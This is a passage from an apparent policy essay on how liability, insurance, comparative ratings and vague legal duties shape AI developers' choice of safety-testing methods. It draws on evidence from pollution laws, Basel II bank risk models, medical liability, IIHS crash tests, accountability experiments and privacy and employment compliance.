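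This helps developers' victims less than it might appear to. The court stressed that a suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and obviously useful. It would be much harder to argue that every developer should have used a controlled trial that costs millions and that only one university group has run. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that falls below custom therefore faces a serious risk of liability, but matching custom is fairly safe unless the better method is cheap and well known.

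Best practice in the EU Code corresponds to custom in the tug case. A duty to reach the state of the art applies that case's reasoning in advance, and it can cover methods more expensive than a radio.

### The ratchet effect and rivals' costs

A developer releases many models, and what it does for one can change what the regulator expects of the next. With the expert regulator, the developer gained 2.5 by running the trial (12.5 in avoided penalties, less the cost of 10). But if the regulator sees that the trial is feasible and treats it as the minimum from then on, the next model costs 10 more to test, which is four times the original gain, and the developer gets no credit for running the trial.

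If a regulator tightens its standard when a developer reveals a better safety method, the developer has reason to hide the method, use it only internally, or not develop it at all. This is called the ratchet effect. The regulator can weaken it by promising not to tighten the standard for some years, although it then has to accept weaker methods from other developers for longer. It can also learn about new methods from universities and other outsiders, since a developer gains little by hiding a method the regulator will soon learn about anyway.

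Competition can reverse the effect. The economist Steven Puller showed in 2006 that a firm may innovate because it hopes the regulator will tighten the standard for everybody. Suppose one developer can run the trial for 4 because it already employs the right biologists, while its main rival would have to spend 20 and delay a launch. The first developer has a good reason to demonstrate the trial publicly if the regulator will then make it compulsory and the rule would bring in more than 4 in extra business.

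This motive to raise rivals' costs requires a small number of competitors, costs that differ significantly between them, and a regulator who responds to what leading firms do. Frontier AI meets the first condition and probably the second. However, the developer will prefer methods that are hard for its rivals to copy, which may not be the ones that prevent the most harm. For example, a test that only one company can run might raise rivals' costs but do poorly at finding dangerous models.

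### Comparing developers with one another

In theory, regulators can avoid the ratchet effect by judging each firm against the others. Andrei Shleifer described this idea, known as yardstick competition, in 1985. He considered a regulator who sets prices for similar firms in separate markets, such as local utilities, without knowing how cheaply they could operate. If the regulator bases each firm's price on the average costs of the *other* firms, a firm that cuts its own costs keeps the whole saving, because the cut doesn't lower the price it can charge later.

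Comparing developers could also help a safety regulator who lacks expertise. Suppose the regulator can't judge a biology test on its merits but can see which of five developers have run a trial. If four have run one, the fifth stands out. Suppose skipping the trial then raises its chance of rejection by 25 percentage points, and rejection would cost it 50. Spending 10 on a trial reduces its expected loss by 12.5, so it runs one too.

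If no developer has run a trial, the question list looks normal, so the first to spend 10 on a trial saves perhaps 1. With no liability, all five developers may run the trial or none may, and either situation can last.

Developers can therefore defeat the comparison by acting together. They don't need a secret agreement, since each can see that going first is expensive and that none of them suffers if they all wait. A handful of companies that exchange staff and belong to the same industry bodies should find this easy. One developer could upset the arrangement if, for example, its customers demand the trial or it wants to raise its rivals' costs.

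In Shleifer's model, a utility earns more for every dollar it cuts from its costs, even if its costs are already the lowest. By contrast, a developer that is comfortably ahead of the others on safety has no penalty left to avoid, so comparing developers encourages those behind to catch up but gives the leader little reason to go further. A regulator could change this by rewarding the leader, for instance with a faster review.

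### Two game-theory models of AI safety rules

Other economists and computer scientists have modelled AI regulation directly, focusing on the relationship between the company that builds a general model and the companies that adapt it for uses such as medicine or law.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) that a weak safety standard can make the final product less safe than no standard. In their model, one company builds the AI and decides how much to invest in its performance and safety. A second, specialist company then invests further in both and sells the product, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for one or both companies. A company that can't profitably meet its minimum stays out of the market.

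In the main numerical example, the unregulated product reaches a safety level of 0.5, with the builder and the specialist each contributing half. Suppose the regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4. Although the product already exceeds that level, the builder can now cut its own safety investment to zero, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference to sell anything. The specialist does exactly what the rule requires, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

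Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak standard of this kind exists whenever costs rise with the square of investment and both companies would have invested in safety and performance anyway. The effect does not occur if the regulator sets a minimum only for the builder. If the regulator sets minimums for both companies slightly above what they were already doing, safety and both companies' profits can all rise. Each company would have liked to invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the rule removes the temptation to leave the work to the other.

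The part about builders is most relevant to Article 55 and SB 53. The backfiring result is more of a warning about laws that apply mainly to businesses using frontier models.

Whether backfiring occurs may also depend on details of the economic model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modeled one AI provider that sells to several competing firms and found no backfiring. The firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. Both the firms and the provider can reduce accidents with additional safety training. The provider bears none of the accident costs directly, but it can charge higher fees for a safer model.

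In this model, competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because each wants an advantage over the others. The provider may invest too little, because its safety work benefits every customer but it bargains with each one separately and captures only part of the value. A minimum standard for either side raises safety or leaves it unchanged, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' earlier result to their model's simpler cost assumptions and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining.

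The fees resemble s in the adoption model because they make the provider bear part of the cost of accidents without a lawsuit. But they reflect only harm to the provider's customers. A stranger who catches an engineered disease has no contract with anyone in the chain, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

Neither model helps much with the choice between the question list and the trial. Both treat safety as a single quantity that the regulator can measure, so the regulator never confuses a strong method with a weak one. Both also assume that firms meet the standard or face decisive consequences. These assumptions make the models useful for deciding which companies to regulate, but they remove the main opportunity for minimal compliance under an open-ended duty.

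### Harm larger than the company can pay for

Liability also weakens when a company is what economists call judgment-proof, meaning the possible harm exceeds what it owns. If the trial lowers the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe by one in 8,000, expected harm again falls by $25 million. But a developer worth $20 billion can pay at most a tenth of the damages, so s can't exceed 0.1 even under perfectly enforced strict liability.

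Liability then contributes at most 2.5 to the developer's decision. With the regulator who can barely tell the methods apart, the total benefit is 3.5, so the developer keeps the question list. With the expert regulator, the total is 15, so the developer runs the trial. This is one reason van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability can supplement safety regulation of frontier AI but can't replace it.

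*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay in full, whether victims might fail to sue, and administrative costs. Developers of frontier AI know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. But a model could cause more harm than any company could pay for, and injuries are difficult to trace to a particular model. Both of these favour regulation.

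Compulsory insurance could pay for damages that exceed a company's assets. Suppose the law requires the developer to carry $100 billion of cover. If the insurer recognises that the trial makes a catastrophe less likely, it can cut the premium by up to $12.5 million, which is more than the trial costs. If the insurer can't tell the trial from the list, the premium stays the same, and the developer has even less reason to be careful because someone else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. Shavell's survey makes the general point that full insurance preserves the incentive to take care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and undermines it if they can't.

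Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, reviews how insurers have influenced safety in other industries. Some have enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research. Others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurers could improve safety at frontier developers, but only with a carefully designed mandate. It would require insurance against catastrophes but not routine losses, encourage developers to form a specialised insurer that they own jointly, and bar each developer from meeting the requirement through its own insurance company.

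Trout notes that developers spend too little on safety research partly because their competitors share the benefits. A joint insurer covering all of them would save money whichever developer used the research, so it might pay for the controlled trial itself and give everyone the results. But it would still have to set premiums for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, and it would have no claims record from which to estimate the trial's value.

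## Statistical studies from banking, pollution, medicine and cars

There are no statistics on AI catastrophes, so this section draws on studies of toxic releases, loan defaults, surgery and car crashes. Researchers measured what firms and doctors did when the law let them choose their methods, when they faced more liability, or when an outsider rated their products. Firms mostly improved what outsiders could measure and did much less about the rest.

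### Factories that had to write plans

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted pollution laws that resemble SB 53. The laws required factories to track their use of certain toxic chemicals and look for ways to use and release less of them. They did not cap releases or require particular equipment. Specialists call this management-based regulation, because it requires a firm to manage a risk but lets the firm choose the goal and the method.

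Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere, using several years of records from just over 31,000 plants. The planning laws reduced toxic releases by roughly 30%, and the effect lasted about six years before fading. Factories under the laws were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for instance by changing a production process, which is closer to adopting a better method than adding a filter at the end would be.

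This supports the hopeful prediction, since the factories improved although no official told them how. The fading of the effect is less encouraging. Perhaps the factories found the cheap improvements in their first plans and little in later ones, or perhaps factories in other states caught up. Six years of progress is a good result for a chemical plant, whose technology changes slowly, but an AI developer would have to keep adopting new methods because its models and the research on testing them change every few months.

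The study's main weakness is that the 14 states differed from the others to begin with. In a 2007 review of *Leveraging the Private Sector*, to which Bennear contributed, Speir noted that releases at first seemed to fall much faster in the planning states. But those states already had lower releases before the laws took effect, which Speir thought undermined the claim that the laws caused the decline. Bennear's journal article accounts for lasting differences between states by following individual factories over time, but the planning states may still have been improving faster for other reasons.

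The factories also reported the figures themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which examined similar state programmes, found that reported releases could rise or fall depending on whether regulators could verify them. Some of the measured improvement may therefore reflect a change in reporting rather than in pollution.

Factories had a financial reason to act on their plans that AI developers often lack. A factory that wastes less solvent buys less of it, so a plan can pay for itself. The controlled trial with novices doesn't reduce a developer's ordinary costs and may delay a launch. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, reviewed four studies of planning requirements, some imposed by governments and others by industry bodies. They concluded that such requirements can improve firms'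 environmental performance, but not strongly or reliably enough to be the main way of protecting the environment.

Managers' attitudes make a large difference too. Robert Kagan, whose research Speir summarises, interviewed managers at 14 pulp mills in several countries and sorted them by their attitude to the environment before looking at any pollution figures. The mills run by "True Believers" released a quarter to a third as much water pollution as those run by "Reluctant Compliers". But over time, the industry's largest gains came when governments tightened standards, and costs seemed to keep even the most committed managers from moving far ahead of competitors.

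Fourteen mills is a small sample, but the pattern is relevant to a handful of AI developers. One developer may test far more thoroughly than another under the same duty simply because its managers care more. We could learn little from that difference about how well the duty works.

### Banks that estimated their own risks

Banks have had more to gain from their own risk estimates than factories had from their plans, which did not change how much pollution the law allowed. Under the international rules known as Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank can use its estimates to determine how much capital it must hold. Capital is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Banks usually prefer to hold less of it, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do.

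Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion to ordinary companies, and 2% of them will default each year. A model that underestimates this rate benefits the bank as follows.

1. The bank's staff build a model that estimates each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A supervisor must approve the model, but the staff choose most of the data and assumptions.
2. The bank enters the estimates into a formula that the regulator has fixed. With an honest estimate of 2%, the formula requires about €92 million of capital. With an estimate of 1%, it requires about €74 million. (These results assume loans of average length and standard losses after a default.)
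3. The optimistic model frees €18 million. The bank can pay this out to shareholders or use it to lend more, since €92 million of capital now supports about €1.24 billion of loans.
4. The borrowers are as risky as before, but the bank has less money to absorb the losses.
5. The supervisor can't quickly prove the estimate wrong. If the bank has 100 borrowers who default independently of one another, there is a 40% chance that at most one defaults in the first year. The 1% estimate would then look right, or even cautious.

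If three defensible models give estimates of 1%, 1.5% and 2%, the bank's staff can choose the lowest without lying.

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) tested whether this happened, using records of individual loans in Germany. Banks introduced the new approach in stages, so for some years the researchers could compare loans under the banks' own models with loans under the traditional rules. They concluded that banks "optimized" their models to lower their capital requirements. Banks systematically underreported risk, and those with more to gain underreported it more.

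In the 2014 working paper of the same title, Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. At that margin, a forecast of 1% would mean a true rate of 1.5% to 2%. Loans made under the model-based approach also defaulted more often than other loans, although the rules treated them as safer. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk even though their official estimates left it out.

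The timing is the study's main weakness. The reform came just before the global financial crisis, so even a model built in good faith on data from calm years would have predicted too few defaults. But the crisis doesn't easily explain why banks with more to gain made larger errors, or why they charged more for loans they reported as safe. The results also come from one country, where banks could choose whether to use their own models, and those that did may have differed from the rest.

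An AI developer that grades its own model is in a similar position. Under the Code of Practice, for example, a model that reaches a higher risk tier needs stronger safeguards. The developer's staff decide how long to test the model, which tools to give it and how to combine the scores, and more than one choice may be defensible. The temptation to choose methods that lower the score is probably greatest near the boundary between two tiers, where a small reduction can avoid the extra safeguards. A bank, by contrast, gains a little from every small reduction in its estimate.

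The comparison with interest rates also suggests that an AI regulator could check a developer's risk reports against its private decisions, which may reveal what it really thinks of a model's risk. For example, if a developer reports that a model is of little use to hackers but keeps most of its own staff away from the model for security reasons, officials have grounds to ask why.

Banks were easier to supervise than AI developers in one respect, because supervisors could compare a bank's risk estimates with the number of borrowers who defaulted. Among 10,000 borrowers, a 1% default rate means about 100 defaults in a year and a 2% rate means about 200, so a supervisor can easily tell them apart. Supervisors still approved models whose risk estimates were too low. An AI regulator who doubts a developer's estimate of the risk from biological weapons has no such count to compare it with.

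### Liability, research and retreat

Most statistical studies of liability measure whether the prospect of lawsuits makes firms do more research or introduce fewer products, not whether firms adopt safer methods.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that product liability can either raise or lower firms' research spending. They compared American manufacturing firms' expected liability costs in the early 1980s with the share of sales that the firms spent on research and development. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised this share by 15%, for example from 4% to 4.6%. At very high levels of liability costs, it lowered the share.

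The link was stronger for research on products than for research on production processes. This makes sense if firms were redesigning their products to avoid lawsuits, since courts were paying more attention to defective designs at the time. But research spending is only a rough sign of safety, because a firm can also spend it on making a product faster. Causation could also run the other way, because firms with many new products may attract more lawsuits.

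A frontier AI developer is hard to place on this curve. Because injuries from AI are hard to trace, its liability costs may be small in most years, yet a single catastrophe could ruin it. The manufacturers in the sample are a poor guide to such a company.

Medical implants provide better evidence about cause and effect, because liability for them rose suddenly. Around 1990, the maker of a jaw implant went bankrupt after many of its implants failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, which had brought them little revenue. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. The suppliers' own polymer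 patenting did not change significantly.

Galasso and Luo later studied lawsuits against leading medical device makers in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026). After lawsuits over one category of device, both the defendants and other firms in that category introduced fewer new products. They found no such decline in other categories and no slowdown in patenting. The firms apparently kept inventing but became more reluctant to launch new products.

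A frontier AI developer resembles the plastics suppliers when it sells model access to a company that makes, say, hospital software. If that use brings in little money and a lot of legal risk, the developer may forbid it and leave the model unchanged. Withdrawing may be the right response to some dangers, and fewer launches of a dangerous model could be a benefit. The implant studies count patents and product launches, which don't show whether firms tested their products better, and the counts leave out the patients whom bad implants would have injured. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that liability changes what firms sell than that it leads them to use better safety methods.

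### Doctors who followed the standard in the law

American courts once judged many doctors by what other doctors in their area did. Over several decades, states replaced this local standard with a national one. Because they switched at different times, Michael Frakes could study how doctors' habits changed when courts began comparing them with doctors nationwide.

Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, measured how often doctors used various treatments and diagnostic procedures. After a state adopted the national standard, the gap between its rates and the national rates shrank by 30% to 50%. Suppose doctors across the country perform an operation on 30 of every 1,000 patients, while those in one state perform it on 20. After the switch, a gap of 10 would shrink to between 5 and 7. (The patient numbers are invented.)

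Frakes (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found a similar shift in county-level surgery rates. The shift was stronger in rural counties, perhaps because medical practice there had been further from the national norm.

Other changes to liability law seem to matter less. In a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Frakes and Jena found that liability had only a limited effect of its own on the quality of care. Most earlier research had looked at reforms such as caps on damages, which change how much a negligent doctor pays. Frakes and Jena suggest the effect is small because the law largely holds doctors to the customs of their profession. A doctor who already follows custom has little to fear from larger damages. Changing the standard doctors are held to may improve care more than changing the damages.

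This is some of the best evidence that the wording of a legal standard can change how professionals act. If the same is true in AI, the difference between "best practice" and "state of the art" in the Code of Practice could affect how AI developers act.

The studies have limits, however. States did not adopt the national standard at random, so some may have adopted it when their doctors were already becoming more like doctors elsewhere. Moving toward the national average could also make care worse. A state where doctors rightly avoided an overused operation would have come closer to the average by performing it more often.

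AI developers also have more influence over custom than doctors do. The doctors moved toward a standard they had no power to keep low, because one doctor among hundreds of thousands can't noticeably change the national rate of an operation. If five companies make up the frontier, each accounts for a fifth of the custom by which a court might judge it.

### A crash test on one side of the car

The car industry is the clearest example of what comparison by an outsider can achieve. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings from good to poor. It has no legal power over manufacturers.

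In 2012 IIHS introduced the small-overlap test. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with only the outer quarter of its front, as if its corner had struck a tree. The impact largely misses the main structure that protects people in an ordinary frontal crash. IIHS put the barrier on the driver's side because every car has a driver, while the passenger seat is often empty.

When the rating program began, about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating and 40% a poor one, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). Manufacturers responded quickly, and by mid-2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles. Nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

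In 2016 the institute ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that one vehicle would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst performer, the 2015 Toyota RAV4, the crash pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and a door came open. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016), the research paper on these tests, identifies greater intrusion on the passenger's side as the main reason for the lower ratings.

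The engineers also ran an older test, in which the barrier covers 40% of the car's front, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and a Honda CR-V. Both vehicles did well. Mueller explained that many models sell worldwide, and that countries where people drive on the left run this older test on what is the passenger's side in America. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and nobody had been running it on the passenger's side, which helps explain why the RAV4 was weak on that side in a small-overlap crash.

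David Zuby, then the institute's chief research officer, said it had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles sooner, so it would be unfair to treat this purely as gaming. Drivers gained real protection, but four years after the test began, most of the manufacturers in this small sample had not given passengers the same protection.

The institute announced in June 2016 that it might rate the passenger's side, and began doing so in 2017. Automotive Fleet's *10 Cars Excel in IIHS Passenger-Side Crash Test* (2017) reports that 10 of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating in the first round. A car also needed at least an acceptable rating on that side to win the institute's highest award for 2018. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs earned a good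 rating in a later round. By 2023, virtually every vehicle the institute tested was rated good on both sides. These groups contained different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but a rise from one in seven to nearly all is hard to attribute to chance.

Higher ratings also correspond to fewer deaths. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* covers frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020 and adjusts for vehicle type, weight and the driver's characteristics. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 11% for vehicles rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal, though the 5% reduction was not statistically significant. Federal records don't identify small-overlap crashes, so the IIHS researchers had to include all frontal crashes. The benefit is probably larger in small-overlap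 crashes, which the test imitates.

The institute's estimate of its overall effect needs more caution. IIHS (2026) calculated that improvements in response to five of its crash tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. It got this number by estimating how many people would have died if the share of vehicles with good ratings had never risen. But some manufacturers would surely have improved their cars anyway, because of government rules or their customers' wishes.

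The institute also replaces its tests when they stop separating good cars from bad ones. In 2021, after nearly every car had come to do well in its original side test, it introduced a more severe version. A year later it added a measure of back-seat passenger protection to the older frontal test. These changes gave even the leading manufacturers a reason to keep improving. The manufacturers could not delay the changes by agreeing to wait, because they did not write the tests.

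The example supports using comparison to improve AI safety, but rating AI would be harder than rating cars. Anyone with enough money can buy a car and crash it, but an outsider usually needs the developer's cooperation to find out what an AI model can do without its safeguards. Crash ratings also measure forces on a dummy that correspond closely to human injuries, while the question list has a much weaker link to real harm.

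Inspection is a poor substitute for testing. When the engineers removed the bumper covers, five of the seven SUVs looked the same on both sides, yet two of those five sustained substantially more damage on the passenger's side when tested. A manufacturer can strengthen one side by making the metal a few millimetres thicker, which isn't visible from outside. An official who only reads a developer's safety framework could similarly miss a weakness.

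### Who could measure the result

The crash tests worked well because an independent organisation measured every vehicle by the same procedure, and researchers could later check the ratings against deaths on the road. The German banks produced their own measurements and gained from optimistic ones. Defaults eventually revealed the errors, but by then the banks had been operating with less capital. The pollution laws were an intermediate case, in which factories reported their own releases and what they reported depended partly on whether an official could check it.

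This creates a problem for planning laws in particular. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) argues that such laws have the greatest advantage where firms vary widely and regulators find it hard to monitor the results. Frontier AI fits that description well. But a regulator who can't monitor the results also can't easily tell a good plan from a minimal one. Bennear could evaluate the pollution laws only because factories had to report how many pounds of chemicals they released. The published studies may therefore make planning laws look too effective, since researchers can rarely study them in industries where nobody measures the harm.

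The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a report on industries where accidents are rare but disastrous, is similarly cautious. It found that claims about the strengths and weaknesses of different kinds of safety rules are too often anecdotal and that systematic research is lacking.

Even waiting for results helps very little with catastrophic AI risk. Suppose one developer's methods leave a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and another's leave a 0.1% chance. The first still has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the second has a 99% chance. If neither has had one by then, a regulator looking only at the outcome could not tell whose methods were better.

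Less extreme harms are easier to count. Outsiders can record how often people use a model for fraud, or measure how quickly skilled testers get past its safeguards. They could use these measures to rate models, much as the crash ratings do for cars, and developers would probably improve what the raters measured. But nobody yet knows how well such measures predict a catastrophe, and a developer could improve them without reducing the danger of biological weapons.

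## Experiments, interviews and an accident inquiry on vague duties

The statistics on factories and banks show what companies did, but not who inside them argued for a better method or why that person won or lost. Experiments, interviews with compliance staff and the inquiry into a military air crash give some idea of this. They suggest that people under a vague duty do more than the minimum while they can't guess what will satisfy whoever is judging them, but tend to do only what they think will satisfy that judge once they can guess.

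### Editing a document with vague or detailed instructions

Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017), in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, asked people to edit a document. They tested eight versions of the task, varying whether the instructions were general or detailed, whether they mentioned good faith, and whether they provided for a review of the work. Participants could make many kinds of edits, so the researchers could measure compliance separately from performance. Compliance and performance can also differ in AI safety, since a developer can follow its instructions exactly and still test its model badly.

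The researchers expected detailed instructions to increase compliance but harm performance and trust when combined with monitoring. They expected detail to work better when combined with an appeal to good faith. They found that detailed instructions led to better performance than vague ones when people need information and guidance, as they do in editing.

This is a point against open-ended duties, but it applies mainly to companies that don't know what good work involves. A newcomer to AI might do better if the law named a test, while the largest developers need such guidance less.

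An editing task also leaves out most of what makes minimal compliance attractive to a company. Participants could not save millions by editing carelessly, hire a lawyer to defend their edits, or learn over several years which edits reviewers would accept.

### Judging people by their methods or their results

Psychologists distinguish between process accountability, in which people answer for how they worked, and outcome accountability, in which they answer for the result. A developer that submits a showing of adequacy mostly faces process accountability, because it has to explain how it tested its model and why. Strict liability is closer to outcome accountability.

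Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, compared process accountability with outcome accountability using a task in which participants make predictions from several clues that are only partly reliable. Process accountability encouraged participants to follow their rule for reading the clues too often, and outcome accountability encouraged them to depart from it too often.

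An AI developer could make either mistake. If officials judge its methods, it may keep using the list of 300 biology questions long after researchers have shown it to be a poor guide. If they judge only its results, it may drop a sound test on a hunch, because a catastrophe is unlikely in any one year even without the test.

In two further experiments, Patil and colleagues found that group norms can reduce both errors. Self-focused norms weakened the pull toward conformity under process accountability, and norms focused on others restrained deviation under outcome accountability. In the doctoral dissertation *Systemic incongruity* (2014), Patil also studied supervisors at work and found that those who combined collectivist values with process accountability preferred employees who conformed. If such supervisors also decide whom to hire and promote, conformity could become stronger in a company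 than in a laboratory.

Task difficulty also matters. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found in three studies that process accountability consistently improved judgment in fairly simple tasks. The advantage did not extend to complex tasks, in which people have to consider the clues together. Assessing a model is probably complex in this sense, because a high biology score is more worrying if the model can also plan laboratory work and its safeguards are easy to defeat.

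A forecasting tournament in 2014 and 2015 provided a longer test. It was the fourth year of a competition sponsored by IARPA, a research agency that serves American intelligence agencies. Over ten months, 1,850 people forecast, for example, whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The organisers randomly assigned forecasters to three groups, which all received the same training. They judged one group on accuracy, another on the quality of its reasoning and its diligence, and the third on both equally.

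The organisers scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible). The accuracy group's average forecast scored 0.28, the mixed group's 0.30 and the reasoning group's 0.33. The reasoning group fell further behind as the season went on, although the differences between individual forecasters were smaller.

The reasoning group did write the most persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing one, compared with 8.2% for explanations from the accuracy group. But when readers changed their forecasts, the reasoning group's explanations improved their accuracy no more than the others did. Judging people on their explanations thus made them more persuasive but worse at forecasting. An official who judges developers by their model reports could get the same result.

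This doesn't mean regulators should judge AI developers only by results. The forecasters learned the answer to about three of their questions each month, but a developer may never find out whether its estimate of the risk from biological weapons was right.

### An audience whose views nobody knows

Most earlier laboratory studies had favoured process accountability. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of this research, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) offer an explanation relevant to vague duties. Participants in most of the experiments did not know which methods the evaluators considered good. People in that position look for a method they could defend to almost anyone, which makes them think more carefully and consider more than one side.

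Staff in a real organisation usually know what their evaluators accept, so they can adopt the accepted practice, even a defective one, and point to it if something goes wrong. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist and co-author of the review, told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps when people answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

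AI developers will probably meet these conditions less and less over time. When a developer writes its first model report for the AI Office, its staff can only guess what will be acceptable. By the fifth, they have four earlier reports to copy. They also have those reports to defend, because a new test that finds a danger can cast doubt on them.

### Privacy officers who gained power from an unclear law

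American privacy law provides an example of a vague standard that kept changing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and Congress left the agency and the courts to decide what the phrase covers. At first the FTC mostly pursued companies that broke their own privacy policies, much as California's attorney general can pursue a developer that breaks its own safety framework. In 2005 it went further and accused a retailer, BJ's Wholesale Club, of acting unfairly by failing to protect customers' card data, a charge that did not depend on a broken promise.

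In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers at American companies. The officers said that an ambiguous, evolving standard gave them more influence and led their firms to do more than the minimum. They had shifted their attention from procedures, such as getting customers to click "I agree", toward whether a product would violate customers' expectations. They also felt pressure from the market, the press and privacy advocates.

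Uncertainty could help a specialist. If a detailed rule lists eight requirements for a new app, the product manager can tick them off and launch. But if the law forbids unfairness and the FTC keeps broadening what counts as unfair, the manager needs someone who follows the agency closely and can guess what it will object to next. The privacy officer then hears about products earlier and can ask for changes while they are still easy to make. A safety researcher at an AI company could similarly use an unclear duty to argue for the controlled trial.

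Mulligan and Bamberger later expanded the research to almost one hundred interviews in five countries, as they report in *The Modern Privacy Function*. They told Solove that they spoke to engineers and others in the same firms, as well as to regulators. According to the publisher's description of their book, *Privacy on the Ground*, privacy management was strongest in Germany and the United States, where regulation was more ambiguous, while companies in France and Spain, where rules were stricter, tended toward compliance procedures that were not part of everyday work.

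That pattern has possible explanations other than vagueness. German law required many companies to appoint a data protection officer and protected that officer's independence. Germany thus combined open-ended duties with a prescriptive staffing rule, and its privacy officers might have been powerful even under a more detailed law.

The choice of interviewees is a larger problem. For the American study, Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers whom their peers had identified as leaders, so the results describe some of the best companies and are weak evidence about ordinary ones. The officers also had an interest in believing that their work mattered. The interviews record what people said about their companies and do not show whether the companies with powerful officers leaked or collected less data.

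### Courts that accepted what employers had built

The sociologist Lauren Edelman found less encouraging results when she studied another vague duty. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited employers from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains in its summary of her work that the Act did not clearly define discrimination. Employers had to decide what compliance meant. In a 1992 article based on a survey of 346 organisations, Edelman traced how they created equal-opportunity offices and anti-discrimination rules as visible signs of compliance.

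Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, calls what happened next "legal endogeneity", meaning that the companies subject to a law end up shaping its content.

1. The law sets a vague goal, and employers don't know what will satisfy it.
2. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend policies, training and complaint procedures, which spread from one company to the next.
3. An employee sues, and the employer presents these structures as evidence that it treats people fairly.
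4. Judges who see the same structures everywhere begin to treat their existence as evidence of compliance, without asking whether they work.
5. Other employers then have a good reason to adopt the structures and little reason to improve them.

Under two 1998 Supreme Court decisions, *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, an employer can sometimes defend itself against a claim that a supervisor harassed an employee. It must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the complaint procedures it offered. A complaint procedure that employees distrust can therefore still help the employer in court.

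In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred more to employers' structures over time. They deferred most when the plaintiff had little power and when they had to judge something about the employer that they could not observe.

In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on such structures. The study used the same set of cases as the 2011 article, so it is not independent confirmation. Some employers may also have won because they had treated the employee fairly. Still, court opinions record what judges accepted as evidence, and the interviews with privacy officers contain nothing comparable.

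The legal scholar Ari Waldman found a similar pattern in privacy. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed engineers and other product designers, and described his findings as a parallel account to Bamberger and Mulligan's. Privacy barely influenced much of the design work, and many of the designers understood it narrowly. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he argued that companies were passing their duties to compliance staff, lawyers and outside vendors, and that the resulting paperwork was substituting for real protection.

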